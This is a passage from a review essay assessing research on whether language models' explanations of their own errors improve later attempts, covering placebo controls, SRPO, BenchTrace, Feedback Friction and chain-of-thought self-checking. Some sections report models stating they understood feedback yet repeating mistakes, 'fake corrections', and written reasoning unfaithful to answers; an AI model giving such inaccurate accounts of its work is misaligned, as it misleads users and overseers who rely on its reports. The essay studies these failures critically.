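On the edited questions, the content effect is 3.9 points. Real explanations added only 1.8 points compared with training without explanations, so more than half of the effect is harm done by the mismatched ones. These results also come from a small training set. With more examples, training with real explanations often made the models in this study rely more on shortcuts.

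Another of their experiments comes closer to error explanations. It uses five-option questions for which people had written separate explanations of why the right option is right and why the wrong options are wrong. One question is where you would get a dog if you didn't have one. The explanation of the right option describes pet shops, while the explanation of the wrong options says that dogs found outside are strays, that the neighbour's dog belongs to the neighbour, and that a rug is a floor covering.

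BART-large answered 48.3% of questions correctly when trained without explanations. Training on explanations of the right option raised its accuracy by 2.2 points (standard error 1.3), while explanations of the wrong options lowered it by 4.1 points (standard error 1.2). A mixture of both lowered it by 2.3 points. So for this model, explanations of wrong options were worse training material than no explanations. This seems to conflict with An and colleagues' finding that GPT-4's explanations of mistakes helped a much larger model, although their corrections always included a full solution too.

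Ross and colleagues tried to rule out length as the cause by capping every explanation at 96 tokens. But explanations of wrong options averaged 60 tokens and explanations of right ones 29, so the cap would have left most of them unchanged, and the two groups still differed in length. They also suggest that explanations help when their topic is close to the correct answer. This fits Wadhwa and colleagues' finding about key words, since a text about strays and rugs has few words that connect the question to a pet shop.

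### Random words instead of reasons

In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) went further and trained a model on text that explained nothing in place of explanations. The model's task was to rate conversations from 1 to 5 for naturalness, completeness and staying on topic. Three other models supplied the ratings and explanations, and the researchers then trained Mistral-7B on 10,000 rated conversations at a time. Training with explanations worked better than training on ratings alone in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality.

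Reasons for the rating worked about as well as statements of the rater's confidence, which suggests that the kind of explanation didn't matter much. Shah and colleagues then replaced the explanations with random words. The table gives the error in the naturalness ratings, averaged over seven test sets.

| Text added to the rating in training | Mean squared error × 1,000 | Share of the full improvement |
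|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 0% |
| Random dictionary words | 16.8 | 21% |
| Random words from any of the explanations | 15.4 | 45% |
| Random words from explanations of the same rating | 15.0 | 53% |
| Real explanations | 12.4 | 100% |

Models trained on text with none of the intended sentences still showed roughly half of the improvement. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra words act as noise that prevents overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it gets worse on new ones. Models trained on ratings alone often began to overfit after one pass through the data.

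Random words from explanations of the same rating are an imperfect placebo, though, because they still describe the conversation. An explanation of a low rating for naturalness, for example, will often contain words like "repetitive" or "robotic". The dictionary words are a better control, and only a fifth of the improvement remained with them. Shah and colleagues report one score per condition, without a margin of error, so a difference as small as the one between 15.4 and 15.0 could be due to chance.

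They also don't report whether the rating or the explanation came first. It was probably the rating, because the random words didn't cause a collapse like the one Wadhwa and colleagues saw.

### How SRPO trains a model on its own reflections

People or other models wrote all the explanations in these experiments. *SRPO* instead trains a model on reflections about its own attempts, and includes several kinds of corrupted reflection as controls. The method works as follows:

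1. The model attempts a problem and receives the outcome.
2. It writes a reflection of two to five bullet points, about 90 tokens long, on what went wrong or right and what to do next.
3. It makes a new attempt at the original problem without seeing the reflection.
4. The same model, now with the reflection at the top of its prompt, computes how probable it finds each token of that new attempt. It doesn't write anything in this step.
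5. Training makes a token more likely if the reflection raised its probability and less likely if the reflection lowered it.

If $p$ is the reflection, $x$ the problem and $a_t$ the token at position $t$ of the attempt, the reward for that token is

$$r_t = \log \pi(a_t \mid p, x, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})$$

Suppose the model gives the token "12" a probability of 0.4 without the reflection and 0.1 with it. The reward is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4, so training lowers the probability of writing "12" there. A token whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8 with the reflection gets a reward of about +1.4. The algorithm also subtracts the average reward over the attempt and limits the size of each update. Over many rounds, the model should learn to respond without the reflection as if it had been given it.

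SRPO cleanly tests whether explanations improve a model by changing its weights, because the final model answers without any reflection. It also gives far more detailed feedback than ordinary reinforcement learning, which typically scores only the whole attempt. SRPO uses the explanation to reward the answer, unlike *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, which rewards the explanation itself.

### The controls

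The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-8B with different texts in place of the reflection. They tested these models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and in the WebShop simulation.

| Text in view when the model scored its tokens | AIME 2024 | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 54.2% |
| Only whether the previous attempt was correct | 67.2% | 56.8% |
| Reflection written for another problem | 66.5% | 55.8% |
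| Real reflection with shuffled words | 66.2% | 55.4% |
| Real reflection with shuffled sentences or bullet points | 66.8% | 56.1% |
| Fixed advice, such as to verify each step | 67.8% | 57.2% |
| Real reflection | 73.3% | 64.7% |

These conditions match the four in the decomposition, except that each is now a way of training instead of a way of retrying. For AIME:

$$\underbrace{73.3 - 65.8}_{E - R\,=\,7.5} = \underbrace{(67.2 - 65.8)}_{V - R\,=\,1.4} + \underbrace{(66.5 - 67.2)}_{P - V\,=\,-0.7} + \underbrace{(73.3 - 66.5)}_{E - P\,=\,6.8}$$

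The content effect accounts for nearly all of the benefit, including 8.9 of the 10.5 points on WebShop. With the fixed advice as the placebo instead of the mismatched reflection, the content effects are still 5.5 and 7.5 points. The mismatched reflections were within 10% of the real ones in length, so extra text can't explain the gap. Scores with mismatched reflections were also slightly higher than with no reflection, so the placebo did no visible harm of the kind seen in Ross and colleagues' experiment.

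At face value, this is the strongest result so far in favour of self-written explanations, but there are several reasons to discount it somewhat.

### What the real reflections contained

The most important problem is answer leakage. The sample reflection for the geometry problem gives the height and the formula as well as the length of the base, then works out the area as 6. It is a complete solution and doesn't mention an error. With this text in its context, the model will assign a high probability to tokens that lead to 6, and training will push the model towards those tokens even without the reflection.

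The AIME problems are apparently separate from the training problems. The researchers found no run of eight tokens in both sets, so the final model can't have picked up the test answers this way. But worked solutions are good training material for mathematics even without a diagnosis of a mistake. The researchers could have separated the effect of the solution from that of the diagnosis by using the solution alone as another control.

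In a second example, the instruction for writing reflections includes the right answer and a request for a short tip that doesn't give it away. Renze and Guven's experiment had the same weakness.

### Results that are hard to explain

Shuffling the sentences removed 6.5 of the 7.5 points on AIME, which is surprising for a text with only a few bullet points. The geometry reflection would contain the same information if it gave the formula first and the length of the base last. With two bullet points, a random order would leave the text unchanged half the time, unless the researchers excluded such cases. The researchers conclude that the model relies on a coherent chain of reasoning, but separate tips hardly form such a chain.

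This is a problem for either reading of the main result, because reordering should preserve both a correct diagnosis and a leaked answer. One possible reason the corrupted versions all scored within about two points of one another is that the researchers made an error in building or running them.

The score without any reflection is also puzzling. If the prompt contains no reflection, the two probabilities in the reward formula are identical, so every reward is zero and training should change nothing. Yet in the main results, the starting model scored 45.0% on AIME and the version trained without reflections scored 65.8%. Another comparison lists a fine-tuned model at 60.0%, and measured from there the gap would still be 5.8 points. The researchers say that uninformative reflections produce almost no training signal, so something outside the described method must have raised these scores.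 If it raised the scores of every version equally, the comparisons between versions would still hold.

The 6.8-point content effect on AIME amounts to about two problems out of 30. The researchers averaged over five training runs and report margins of about one point, but those margins seem to reflect variation between runs. A different set of 30 problems could easily change the result by more than that. WebShop is a better check on whether the effect depends on the choice of problems, and the conditions rank in the same order there.

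A smaller doubt is that *SRPO* lists results for Qwen3-1.5B and Qwen3-72B, but Alibaba's original Qwen3 release has no models of those sizes. Its dense models have 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and its two mixture-of-experts models have 30 and 235 billion. The earlier Qwen2.5 family includes both sizes, so this may be a labelling mistake. The controls used Qwen3-8B, which exists, and don't depend on the other two models. Still, readers would want these experiments independently replicated before relying on them.

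### Ratings of the reflections

The researchers also had a language model rate 500 reflections for helpfulness, from 1 for irrelevant to 5 for directly actionable. They name GPT-4 as the rater in one place and DeepSeek-V3.2 in another. About 67% of the reflections scored at least 4, and 8% scored 2 or less. Two doctoral students rated another sample of 100. They judged 68–74% effective, meaning that the reflection gave an actionable diagnosis specific to the problem, and 8–10% harmful.

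Retries succeeded more often after reflections with higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.72. The best-rated reflections raised the success rate by 34% on average and the worst-rated by 5%. But a reflection that contains the solution is highly actionable, so leaked solutions would produce the same correlation.

These ratings don't measure truth. Among the reflections that didn't help, 35% misidentified the cause of the failure. The second example in *SRPO* has this fault. A woman places ice cubes in a frying pan over several minutes, and the question is how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The answer is zero because the cubes would have melted, but the model answered 20. After learning that the right option was B, zero, it wrote that the cubes add up to 20 and stay in the pan unless the problem mentions melting.

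The reflection repeats the wrong answer and the assumption behind it, although the researchers present it as correcting a mistake about the averaging period. If anything, training on it should make the model more likely to answer 20.

Errors of this kind may not matter much to the final score. When the researchers removed the worst-rated 8% of reflections and trained again, AIME accuracy was 73.6%, compared with 73.3% without the removal. By this rater's scores, the model also hardly became better at explaining its mistakes during training, even if it became much better at mathematics. The average rating rose only from 3.72 after 100 rounds to 3.79 after 500.

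### Real and mismatched errors in a small code model

*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) reports a more sceptical result. İşcan preregistered the tests, fixing the comparisons and the thresholds for success in advance. The main tests used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and 40 programming tasks chosen to be hard for it. The information about errors came from running the code, so neither test involves a diagnosis written by the model.

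For the weight route, İşcan trained two adapters, which are small add-ons to a model's weights. The first learned from 1,964 examples, each containing a task, a failed program and facts about that program's error. The second learned from the same examples, but with the error facts reassigned so that none stayed with its own task. For the context route, a program chose a repair instruction based on the errors and adjusted its choices along the way. Every version made four attempts at each task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed the visible tests.

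| Route | Version | Tasks solved out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Adapter trained on real errors | 8 |
| Weights | Adapter trained on reassigned errors (placebo) | 10 |
| Weights | No adapter | 8 |
| Prompt | Real error facts | 10 |
| Prompt | Text with the same layout but no facts (placebo) | 12 |
| Prompt | Error facts from another task | 8 |
| Prompt | Real error facts, without the adjustments | 7 |

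Real errors did no better than the placebo through either route. The model with the real-error adapter and the model without an adapter solved the same number of tasks, but again not all the same ones, as each solved four that the other missed. The model with the real-error adapter solved one task that the model with the placebo adapter missed, and missed three that the placebo model solved.

İşcan rightly warns that these results don't show that the real errors and the placebo are equivalent. An adapter trained on real errors had to lead both alternatives by at least four tasks to pass. Even if it had solved four tasks that the placebo missed, and the placebo had solved none that it missed, İşcan's one-sided test would have given a p-value of 1/16 (0.0625), above the usual threshold of 0.05. An experiment this small could detect a large effect but would usually miss a modest one.

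The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, fell by more than 99% for both the adapter trained on real errors and the one trained on reassigned errors. A model can therefore memorise wrong pairings of errors and tasks about as easily as correct ones, so a low loss is not evidence that it learned anything general about errors.

The weight test also mixes the two routes, because in the third and fourth attempts the prompt for any version that hadn't yet solved the task included its own failed program and real facts about the error. This could have hidden an advantage of the real-error adapter, but the adapter showed none in the first two attempts, when the prompts contained no error facts. After those two attempts, it had solved six tasks, compared with eight for the placebo and six for the model without an adapter.

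İşcan's pilot run shows how easily a placebo can produce a false content effect. The first version of the placebo prompt removed the task description along with the error facts. Almost any real explanation would have outperformed it, because the prompt no longer specified what program to write. İşcan noticed this and restored the task description before the main run.

### Why the two studies disagree

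The two studies' results may conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The difference between İşcan's real-error adapter and no adapter is zero, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is compatible with the total benefit of 7.5 points in *SRPO*. The difference from the placebo is −5 points, with a margin of about 10, so the upper end of the range is about +5, slightly below the 6.8-point content effect on AIME. But this margin is rough because the two adapters' results differ on only four tasks.

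Model size might explain the rest of the gap, but the SRPO results don't support this. İşcan's model has 1.5 billion parameters and the one in the SRPO controls has 8 billion, and a small model may not be able to connect an error in one program with a mistake it is about to make in another. However, SRPO's lead over ordinary reinforcement learning was larger for the model listed as 1.5 billion parameters (7.8 points) than for the one with 32 billion (3.8 points). This isn't strong evidence against the importance of size, because the comparison has no placebo and includes one of the models with a doubtful name.

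SRPO also trained on more data, about 16,000 problems compared with fewer than 2,000 examples for İşcan's adapters. Throughout training, SRPO rewarded attempts the model had just written, whereas İşcan's examples were fixed. İşcan also tested only on tasks that were hard for the model. The SRPO scores include problems the model could already solve some of the time, and training can probably help more with those.

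Leakage alone could explain the disagreement. The reflections in SRPO could contain the solution, and in the geometry example they did. In contrast, İşcan's training examples recorded how a program had failed, and İşcan screened the prompts for code and test values that might reveal an answer. Wadhwa and colleagues, and Ross and colleagues, found that explanations helped when their words were closely tied to the correct answer. If the same holds for reflections, the large content effect in SRPO may come mostly from the information they contain about the solution.

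Researchers could test this by editing the reflections that SRPO produces. They would train one model only on the sentences that diagnose the error, another only on those that contribute to the solution, and a third on diagnoses from other problems. A test set of several hundred problems would be large enough to detect a content effect of the size reported on AIME.

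## Whether accurate diagnoses are followed by the matching correction

Researchers can also leave the explanations unchanged, grade each one for accuracy, and see what the model does next. If diagnoses matter, the model should fix a fault more often after diagnosing it correctly than after misdiagnosing it. This tests the diagnosis itself more directly than a placebo does, but accurate diagnoses and good corrections can occur together even if neither causes the other.

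### Grading a diagnosis in three steps

*BenchTrace* contains 1,821 recorded runs by agents on six kinds of task, including text adventure games, ALFWorld's household tasks and online shopping. Two language models marked the main failures in each run, and a human expert settled their disagreements. Researchers then ask a model whether anything went wrong in a run (detection), at which steps (location), and what the mistake was (diagnosis).

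A second test measures whether an agent avoids the same type of failure later. The agent receives the record of a run that contains the failure, sometimes followed by records of up to nine runs without it. The agent then takes over a run just before a failure of that type originally happened, and a program checks whether the agent repeats that type of failure in the remaining steps.

The table relates the two tests only for operation failures. These are mistakes in a single step, such as repeating an action after a warning that it doesn't work.

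| What the model got right about the earlier run | Cases | Failure avoided in these cases | Failure avoided in all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3,302 | 38.5% | 25.0% |
| Detection and location | 745 | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| Detection, location and diagnosis | 363 | 48.5% | 37.3% |

The first row provides very little evidence because the models almost always noticed that something had gone wrong. The published rates imply only about eight cases in which they didn't. The avoidance rate was 11 points higher when the models got all three answers right, but five points lower when they got the location right.

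The rows overlap because the 745 cases with the right location include the 363 fully correct ones. In the other 382, the model found the right step but misdiagnosed the mistake. Agents avoided the failure in about 21% of those cases, roughly half the rate for cases where the model didn't find the step.

*BenchTrace* suggests that locating an error without correctly diagnosing it gives the agent nothing to act on and may mislead it. The lack of guidance can't fully explain the result, because a model that looked at the wrong step had no useful guidance either. So either the half-right explanations did harm, or these cases were harder to begin with.

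It is also unclear whether the agents ever used the diagnoses that were graded. The researchers graded quiz answers, not the notes that an agent stored and later read. Many of the recorded runs also came from other models, so a model was often explaining another model's failure. The table therefore shows that agents did better when the model could diagnose a failure, but not that a particular written diagnosis helped.

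A model can succeed more often while avoiding a particular failure less often. On BabyAI, a set of tasks in a simple grid world, Qwen3-32B won 4.9% of games without memory and 33.5% with a memory system called ReMem. But it avoided the target failure in 24.0% of cases without memory and 14.6% with ReMem.

### Explanations that resemble the next attempt

*ReflectEvo* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3-8B's explanations of its errors with the reasoning that followed them. The model answered a question, was told that its answer was wrong, wrote an explanation and tried again. The researchers scored how similar in meaning each explanation was to the new reasoning, grouped the cases by similarity, and calculated each group's accuracy.

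Accuracy rose with similarity on four datasets of reading, everyday reasoning and fact-checking questions. The relationship was flat or slightly negative on MATH and on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Li and colleagues take the positive results as a sign that error-specific explanations lead to better corrections.

However, similarity doesn't measure whether an explanation is accurate. A model that restates its mistake in its explanation and then makes it again will produce two similar texts. Both texts also discuss the same question, and they may resemble each other more when the question is simple.

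There is also no sign that explanations helped more where the correlation was stronger. All four datasets with a positive correlation come from the part of the study that used BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks. Before any special training, Llama-3-8B reached 51.0% on that part by its second attempt with an explanation and 52.4% without one. On MBPP, it reached 45.8% with an explanation and 44.0% without. Each test had 500 questions, so these differences could easily be chance.

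### How task difficulty can create the correlation

On easy tasks, a model is more likely to diagnose its error correctly and more likely to succeed on its next attempt. Task difficulty alone can therefore produce a correlation between accurate diagnoses and successful retries. In the invented example below, a model fails 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, explains each failure and retries. The explanations have no effect, so within each group the retries succeed equally often after accurate and inaccurate diagnoses.

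| Failed tasks (invented numbers) | Retries solved after an accurate diagnosis | Retries solved after an inaccurate diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Hard | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Deleting every explanation would leave the results unchanged. In the bottom row, the success rate is 30 points higher with accurate diagnoses only because most accurate diagnoses come from easy tasks.

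Part of the pattern in *BenchTrace* could come from which tasks happen to fill each row of its table, because the table pools six very different kinds of task. Without memory of earlier runs, Qwen3-32B avoided the target failure in 15% of ALFWorld cases and 58% of shopping cases. Its diagnosis score also varied, from 0.13 out of 1 on group travel planning to 0.71 on BabyAI. The reported p-values match a simple comparison of pooled rates, which doesn't allow for these differences between tasks. The same objection applies to the correlation in *SRPO* between the rated quality of reflections and the improvement that followed.

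Two other comparisons in *BenchTrace*, which hold the tasks fixed, are less encouraging. In the first, Qwen3-32B avoided failures more often with Reflexion than without memory on five of the six kinds of task, but the average gain was only about 1.3 points. In the second, GPT-4.1 was clearly better than Qwen3-32B at diagnosing failures in ALFWorld and the text adventures, but with Reflexion it avoided them only about as often. The rates were 16.5% for GPT-4.1 and 16.1% for Qwen3-32B in ALFWorld, and 30.0% and 31.9% in the text adventures.

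Accurate diagnoses could still be useful despite these results, because only about 11% of the cases in the table had a fully correct one. If each correct diagnosis raised the chance of avoiding the failure by 11 percentage points, the overall rate of avoiding failures would rise by just over one point, which is about what Reflexion achieved.

A correct diagnosis may also be too specific to help elsewhere. *BenchTrace* includes a reflection on a detective game that lists which rooms to enter and describes the restaurant as a death trap. These details help only in replaying that game. When a new run immediately followed a failure in a different text adventure, every memory system scored below the agent without memory.

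The best way to remove the effect of question difficulty is to compare several explanations of the same failure. The data may already exist, because Li and colleagues collected around ten or more explanations of each failure, with a new attempt after each one. If researchers graded those explanations for accuracy, they could check whether the accurate ones led to success more often on the same question. They would still have to exclude explanations that were accurate because they contained the solution.

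### Breaking the same rule twice

In an experiment on writing trick questions, Weatherhead and colleagues measured how often a model repeated a fault after criticising its own work. Each of the eight models wrote four questions per session over eight sessions. A question counted as valid only if it had a tempting wrong answer and one right answer, was clear and fairly simple, and didn't copy a known puzzle. Three language models judged the questions, and a question failed if any of them objected.

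The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44% overall, but it rose much more when the models could adapt existing puzzles (from 29% to 60%) than when they had to invent questions (from 17% to 28%).

When a replacement failed, it broke the same rule as the original in 85% of cases, compared with the 75% expected by chance. The chance figure is high because a few kinds of failure were so common that two failures would often match by accident. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated it by shuffling the failure types among the 567 failed replacements 10,000 times, swapping them only between replacements with the same version of the task and the same form of advice. In 95% of the shuffles, between 72.1% and 77.3% of the types matched the original failure, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

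This is good evidence that the models' failures persisted, but weaker evidence that their critiques had no effect, because the 85% figure leaves out every replacement that succeeded. Suppose a critique helps a model fix a fault half the time, and fixing the fault makes the question valid. The figure would exclude those successes, and nearly all the remaining failures would be repeats.

Differences between the models could also explain the excess over chance, regardless of what the critiques contained. The shuffling mixed the eight models together, so if one model tends to copy puzzles and another tends to write questions that are too complicated, each will repeat its own kind of failure more often than in the shuffled data.

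Comparing the forms of advice partly avoids both problems. Among failed replacements, the same violation returned in 84.4% of cases after a self-written explanation and in 88.8% after a bare request to replace the question. With about 130 cases in each group, a four-point difference could easily be chance. The explanations didn't noticeably change which rule the models broke when they failed again.

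A model can state a rule correctly and still break it. In one example, OpenAI's o4-mini noted that it must not use questions from the existing test, but chose a well-known puzzle about lily pads that keep doubling in number. It reasoned that the puzzle was widely shared but not part of the test, when in fact it is one of the test's standard questions. On its next attempt, the model gave the same justification and chose the same puzzle. Repeating the rule didn't help because the model was wrong about whether the rule applied.

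### Better explanations from a stronger model

Researchers can test whether explanations cause improvement by giving a model better explanations of the same failures. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, Llama-3-8B answered 38.8% correctly by its second attempt without any explanation, 36.2% with its own explanations, and 46.2% with GPT-4o's. The questions and first attempts were the same, so question difficulty can't explain the ten-point gap between the model's own explanations and GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o may have hinted at the answers.

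Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, went further by trying to make the explanations nearly perfect. When a model gave a wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the error using the correct answer and, where one existed, a full worked solution. The model then tried again, for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier answers and GPT-4.1 mini's explanations in its prompt. They tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with and without extended thinking) on nine tasks.

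The explanations helped a lot. Llama-4-Maverick solved 14 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (about 47%) with the verdict alone and 22 (73.3%) with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations. Its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from about 86% to 96.5%. The other two Llama models also gained between 27 and 33 percentage points on AIME.

Some of this gain probably comes from answer leakage, because Jiang and colleagues masked the final answers but left the steps that lead to them. In one example, a man has 58 golf balls, loses 23 and then loses two more. The explanation includes the instruction to subtract 2 from 35, so the model only has to do that subtraction.

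Even so, the models didn't reach what Jiang and colleagues call the target accuracy, which is how well an ideal model would do if it made full use of the feedback it received. The target is lower on tasks where the feedback was poor. After ten rounds of correction, even the best models were 15–25% below the target on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. On multiplication problems with the unfamiliar rules of base-16 arithmetic, no model scored above 20%.

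To find out why some questions remained unsolved, Jiang and colleagues had o4-mini classify them. For Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, o4-mini attributed most of them to the model's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. The share ranged from 63% on MMLU Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to 100% on AIME. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked. Some of these percentages are based on very few questions; the GPQA figure of 85.7%, for example, would fit six questions out of seven.

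The target may also be higher than the feedback allows. In one example of a model failing to use feedback, Llama-4-Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution and answered wheat. GPT-4.1 mini's feedback was to review the historical timeline and work out which crop came first, but it didn't name the crop. Llama-4-Scout answered wheat again. It should at least have tried another option, but the feedback didn't contain the fact it needed, and it had no way to look it up. Using the feedback fully would have allowed a better guess but wouldn't have guaranteed a correct answer.

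Other results also suggest that models sometimes fail to act on feedback they have read. In more than 95% of cases, the models wrote that they understood the feedback and would change their answer, but they often didn't. On multiple-choice questions, they often kept choosing the same one or two options over several rounds instead of trying the others. So a model's statement that it has understood its mistake is poor evidence that it won't repeat it.

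Models were less likely to correct an answer when they were confident in it, as measured by how little the meaning of their answers varied across repeated samples. A simpler measure, the average probability of the tokens in the first answer, didn't predict whether they would correct it. Jiang and colleagues forced more variety by having two Llama models write 25 answers in each round, at rising temperatures, and discarding any answer the model had already given. Accuracy rose without needing better diagnoses, but it stayed below the target.

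More recent results suggest that models can often use outside feedback to fix their responses to ordinary requests. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions made with and without feedback on 1,000 naturalistic cases. A large model fixed the problem 89% of the time with feedback and 70% without, and a small model fixed it 53% of the time with feedback and 26% without.

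### Following an explanation that is wrong

A model can also follow a bad explanation, as some agents in Zhao and colleagues' study did with lessons from earlier tasks. In *MAR*, Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025) found examples of this when they repeated the original Reflexion experiments and tested a version in which several critics debate each failure.

In one example, the agent correctly answered "Stone Brewing Co." when asked for a brewery based in Escondido, California. The scoring program accepted only "Stone Brewing" and marked the answer wrong. The agent's critics, all copies of GPT-3.5, then had to explain an error that didn't exist. By the fifth attempt, the agent had dropped the right answer and was still searching for breweries when it ran out of steps.

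In a clearer case, the verdict that the model's program had failed was correct, but the model explained the failure wrongly. The HumanEval problem "double_the_difference" requires a function that adds up the squares of the positive odd integers in a list. In its reflection, the model wrote that the function should double the difference between the elements of the list. It then rewrote the whole program to do that, which left the program further from the task than the first version.

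In this case, the model gave a false explanation and made a matching wrong correction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models always ignore their reflections. Unlike the model in the mug example, this one appears to have followed its explanation closely, with a worse result.

But one case can't establish that the explanation caused the rewrite. The function's misleading name was available to the model throughout, and it may have led to the same misreading of the task in both the reflection and the program. If so, deleting the reflection might not have prevented the mistake. Researchers could test this by starting from the same failed program and generating many new attempts, some with this reflection, some with a correct one and some with none. If programs that double a difference appeared mainly after the false reflection, that would be good evidence that it caused them.

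The case also can't show how often this happens, and Ozer and colleagues call it a recurring failure without counting the instances. Their version with several critics raised GPT-3.5's score on HumanEval from 76.4% to 82.6%, possibly by preventing some bad explanations. But it allowed up to three attempts at each problem, while their Reflexion runs apparently allowed only two, so the extra attempt may account for some or all of the gain.

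## Self-checking within a chain of thought and measurements inside the model

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, and it often includes criticism of their earlier steps. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that calculates the side of an octagon as about 4.14 inches, writes that it should compute this more accurately, and gets 4.14 again. The attempt, the criticism and any correction are all in one text, whereas Reflexion puts them in separate prompts.

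Researchers can cut or edit a chain of thought at any point and see whether the answer changes. But the model isn't told partway through whether its work is correct. It has to detect any errors itself, and much of what it checks is already right.

### Early tests of written reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues proposed two tests that later studies build on. In the truncation test, they cut off a chain of thought after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer halfway through, the second half probably didn't determine it. In the inserted-mistake test, they added an error to the chain and checked whether the answer changed. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports that the results varied widely and that larger models tended to be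 less faithful to their written reasoning.

Truncation removes a sentence together with everything after it, so it can't show what one sentence contributed. *LIFT* (2025), which uses truncation as a score, takes a low score to mean that the earlier text already settles the answer. Lanham and colleagues also warn that reasoning written after the model has reached an answer may still accurately describe how the model reached it.

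### What happens after the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often self-checking changes an answer. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked every line that stated a candidate answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of the 426 answers they reviewed. Kang and colleagues counted the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection.

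Over 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The second figure understates how useful self-checking is, because the total includes reflections on answers that were already right. The models also reflected more on easier problems, where there was less to correct.

The change in accuracy is a better measure. Final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than first answers, depending on the model, and the reflections took up 17% to 48% of the text.

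Kang and colleagues also tried removing the reflections, using a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it wrote a candidate answer. The model's average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Its error rate was therefore about a fifth lower with the later text (15.3%) than without it (19.1%). Some of the difference may come from the detector stopping the model too early, on a line that didn't contain a real answer.

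This doesn't show that diagnosing errors helped. If a model solves a problem again by another method and gets a different answer, Kang and colleagues count the new solution as a reflection, even if the model never says what was wrong with the old one. That is closer to a retry with the first attempt still in the model's context. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses a stricter definition and counts only steps where the model openly assesses or revises its own thinking, as in "I may have made a mistake".

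### Checks before the first answer

Counting only what follows a candidate answer also misses earlier corrections. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had language models label how each step relates to earlier ones in 1,260 chains of thought on mathematics, science and debating questions. The chains averaged 19.1 checks of an intermediate step and 6.1 checks of a whole answer.

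When a step explicitly corrected an earlier one, the new step was more likely to be valid. The model was also significantly more likely to use the correction than the original step in reaching a correct final answer. Self-checking therefore seems to fix more errors than a comparison of the first and final answers would show, although this relies on another language model's judgement of which steps were valid.

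### Errors that survive self-checking

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *FoE* (short for "Forest of Errors"). They compared the first solution in each chain with the later ones, using five models on AIME 2025 and the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Their figures imply that the later solutions corrected only 1–8% of wrong first solutions, depending on the model and the test.

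The researchers also report that later solutions turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. Their percentages leave out cases where the first and later solutions were both right, which makes the harm look larger. Qwen3-32B's overall accuracy on AIME 2025 was 68.9%. If that figure applies to the same runs, its first solutions were right about 71% of the time, so the later ones lowered its accuracy by only about two points. When the researchers stopped this model early, its accuracy was practically unchanged at 69.0%, and it wrote 42% less text.

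That seems to conflict with the loss Kang and colleagues found. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B lost 5.8 points when Kang and colleagues' detector stopped it at its first candidate answer, but gained 0.2 points when Jiang, Dong and colleagues stopped it early. The difference may be due to when each method stops the model. Jiang, Dong and colleagues repeatedly interrupted it, asked for its answer in four different wordings, and stopped it only once the answers agreed. Further checking may help mainly while the answer is still unstable. This is tentative because the test has only 30 problems.

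A simple formula shows why the benefit is often small. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $c$ the chance that checking fixes a wrong answer, and $h$ the chance that it spoils a right one. The change in accuracy is

$$(1-a)\,c - a\,h$$

If 90% of a model's first answers are right and self-checking corrects a fifth of the wrong ones, accuracy rises by two percentage points. That gain disappears if self-checking also makes just over 2% of the right answers wrong. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves a related result for a simplified task, in which the checker doesn't have to be strong and self-checking improves accuracy as long as the checker's errors stay within certain bounds.

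### Fake corrections and root causes

Jiang, Dong and colleagues also linked errors in a chain to the earlier errors that seemed to cause them, forming trees that each start from a root error with no earlier cause. They describe the share of errors that self-checking removes as "extremely limited".

Researchers inserted a notice about an early mistake into Qwen3-8B's chains of thought to see how the model would respond. During its first solution, the model corrected the mistake 67.1% of the time. In 32.4% of cases it made a fake correction, changing the wording but continuing with the same faulty logic. During later solutions, real corrections fell to about 5%, fake ones rose to 64.2%, and the model left the error alone in 31.1% of cases.

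The researchers supplied the notice, so the experiment tests how the model uses outside information about an error. A fake correction is a clear example of decorative text, and it resembles the replacement trick questions that broke the same rule as the originals.

Another of their experiments suggests that correcting a root error helps more than correcting a later one. When the researchers fixed a later error but left its cause in place, the same cause soon produced another error in 84% of cases. Fixing the root error instead reduced the number of errors in the tree to 42% of what it would otherwise have been. A diagnosis that finds the root cause could therefore be much more useful than one that finds a symptom. However, the researchers supplied these corrections, and language models judged which error had caused which.

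### Training on more self-checking

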